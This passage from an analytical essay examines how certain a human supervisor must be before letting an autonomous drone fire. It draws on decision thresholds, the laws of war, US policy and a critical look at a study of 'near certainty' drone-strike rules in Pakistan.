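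A supervisor who is out of danger also loses an excuse that soldiers under fire have. Luban notes that people may prefer their own lives to a stranger's without claiming to be more important. A third party who decides for them, such as an officer writing rules of engagement, has no such reason. The same seems true of a supervisor at a console, who may give the soldiers' lives their full weight but isn't entitled to add the extra weight that a frightened soldier may give his own.

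A supervisor risks other people's lives whether or not she lets the drone fire. Holding fire can endanger the patrol, and that choice may seem too easy for someone who is not in danger herself, but firing can kill the farmer, who did not agree to that risk. Her commanders can decide before the mission how much danger the patrol should accept, so she need not decide that alone.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

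Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, a person must be considered a civilian if there is doubt. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The supervisor's veto is a way to carry out this last duty.

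Neither article gives a probability. If "doubt" meant any doubt at all, the threshold would be 100%, W/M would be infinite and hardly anyone could lawfully fire. Luban points out that the law never defines "feasible" or specifies how much risk soldiers must take to spare civilians. He thinks it does rule out one of the disputed positions, because it doesn't distinguish between civilians by nationality.

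The United States has not ratified the protocol. Its position on targets whose status is in doubt has changed, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. In the 2015 manual, the Pentagon quoted the treaty's rules on doubt but denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Under the July 2023 revision, decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, according to another Lieber Institute article. A footnote qualifies the presumption.

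The Department of Defense said the update made the requirements for protecting civilians clearer. A Lawfare article argued that the update changed little, because the earlier text had come close to stating the presumption.

The presumption in the new text determines what the supervisor should conclude when she lacks enough evidence, but the text still doesn't specify how much is enough. In the earlier example, 68% of the machine's nominations were real threats. If a nomination alone "indicates" a military objective, it overcomes the presumption before she has looked at the screen. But if "indicates" requires 95% certainty, the presumption will still hold for most nominations after she has looked.

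### Certainty as a ratio

Rearranging the threshold formula gives the cost ratio that any required level of certainty implies. A standard of 95% treats a wrongful engagement as 19 times as bad as a missed threat, because 0.95/0.05 is 19. The table shows what several standards would mean for the supervisor in the earlier example, whose machine nominated 95 threats and 45 harmless objects.

| Certainty required | Implied W/M | Harmless objects fired on | Threats engaged |
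|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 18 | 85 |
| 75% | 3 | 7 | 66 |
| 90% | 9 | 2 | 39 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.6 | 23 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.02 | 3 |

If the supervisor had to be at least 95% certain before firing, only about one shot in 40 would be wrongful, because most shots would exceed that minimum. But the drone would engage fewer than a quarter of the nominated threats. A better view of the road would ease this trade-off, whereas with a stricter standard alone, the drone would make fewer wrongful shots but also engage fewer threats.

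### A limit that more soldiers cannot buy

Many people would reject putting a number on a farmer's life. They think the supervisor has a duty not to kill someone who may be innocent, however much good the killing would do. Luban's duty to protect people from one's own violence is close to this view, although he still compares risks.

The two views give different answers when more soldiers are in danger. Suppose W/M is 19 when one soldier is at risk, so the threshold is 95%. With 20 soldiers at risk, M is 20 times as large, and the threshold falls to 19/39, or about 49%. Someone who treats the farmer's death as a loss to weigh against the soldiers' deaths should now fire on a truck even if it is slightly more likely to be harmless than hostile. Someone who accepts a constraint will still require 95%. Criminal courts similarly do not accept weaker proof of guilt for more serious crimes.

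A constraint must still specify how certain a shooter has to be that the target is not innocent. Forbidding every shot that might kill an innocent person would forbid nearly all shots, and requiring 99% certainty instead of 95% means failing to shoot more real threats in order to kill fewer innocent people. A defender of the constraint can answer that the required certainty should depend on how much evidence we owe someone before killing him, not on how many soldiers are nearby. That seems reasonable, but it does not identify the level of certainty to require.

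A supervisor who does not use her veto might claim that the machine killed the farmer and she only allowed it, so a constraint against killing does not apply to her. This defence is weak if she switched the weapon on or accepted the job of controlling it. Article 57 also requires people to cancel an attack when they find that the target is civilian, so standing by can breach it.

The supervisor could combine the two views by vetoing whenever the chance of a threat is below a fixed minimum or the threshold from the cost ratio, whichever is higher. The minimum would protect the farmer when the patrol was large. The threshold from the cost ratio could be higher than the minimum when, for instance, the truck might be a school bus.

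### Near certainty in Pakistan

In May 2013, Obama announced that drone strikes outside declared war zones would require "near certainty" that the target was correctly identified and that no civilians would be hurt. The previous standard had been "reasonable certainty". Raman and colleagues studied whether the change reduced civilian deaths in Pakistan, using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's strike records.

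They looked for a sudden drop in monthly deaths on the date the policy took effect, after allowing for the trend on either side. This method, called regression discontinuity in time, attributes the drop to whatever changed on that date. They chose July 2011, almost two years before the speech, because officials told them the government had introduced the standard well before announcing it.

| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
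|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| All deaths per month | 44.2 | 19.1 |
| Share of the dead who were combatants | 69% | 95% |
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |

The main estimate is that the policy prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month. The policy also prevented an estimated 320 civilian casualties in all.

The statistical evidence for these figures is weaker than it may appear. In the most cautious test, a drop this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the policy had no effect. With four years of data on each side of the cutoff, the estimated drop shrank to between eight and nine deaths a month, and that probability rose to 14%. An analysis of individual strikes found no sudden drop in deaths.

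Raman and colleagues also chose the cutoff date partly by searching the casualty data for the point where the trend broke, so testing for a drop in deaths at that date makes the result look stronger than it is. By Lewis and Vavrichek's count, the share of strikes that killed civilians had already fallen steeply by 2010. The article also reports 351 strikes in the text but 430 in a table.

If the policy did save lives, its checks may have done so by helping officials tell fighters from civilians, which would raise their sensitivity, rather than by raising anyone's criterion. The policy required positive identification where suspicious behaviour had sometimes been enough, and it added legal reviews and closer estimates of likely harm.

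If the criterion had risen but sensitivity had not changed, we would expect the strikes to kill fewer combatants too. Combatant deaths did fall, from about 32 a month to 17, but without a detectable break in July 2011. The lack of a detectable break is a slight hint that sensitivity improved, though a modest break could easily have gone undetected. Nobody counted the real threats that officials spared, so we can't tell from the study how many more they missed.

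The study is therefore modest evidence that a declared standard, with procedures to enforce it, can reduce civilian deaths. The officials who approved these strikes also usually had far longer than eight seconds to decide, and few of the strikes were meant to rescue a patrol.

### What current rules say about a veto

None of the main rules on autonomous weapons sets a numerical threshold for how likely a threat must be before a supervisor may let a shot proceed. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires operators to follow the law of war and their rules of engagement, but it gives no such threshold.

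Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in September 2026, so a new version may already have replaced it or may soon do so. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes continuing disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. A clearer definition would settle which weapons the directive covers, but their supervisors would still need a criterion.

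The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 comes closest to acknowledging the gap. NDTV reports that it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not supply, because relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

Government experts have also been negotiating on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, under a mandate that runs to the end of 2026. Their 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", again without specifying how sure a person must be. A final text could still add a standard of certainty, but states that disagree about how much risk soldiers should take for foreign civilians would probably struggle to agree on one.

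Armies keep many of their operational rules of engagement secret, so those rules might contain a criterion. If they don't, the supervisor has to choose one herself before the countdown ends, and the ratio she knows best is probably the one based on her own losses.
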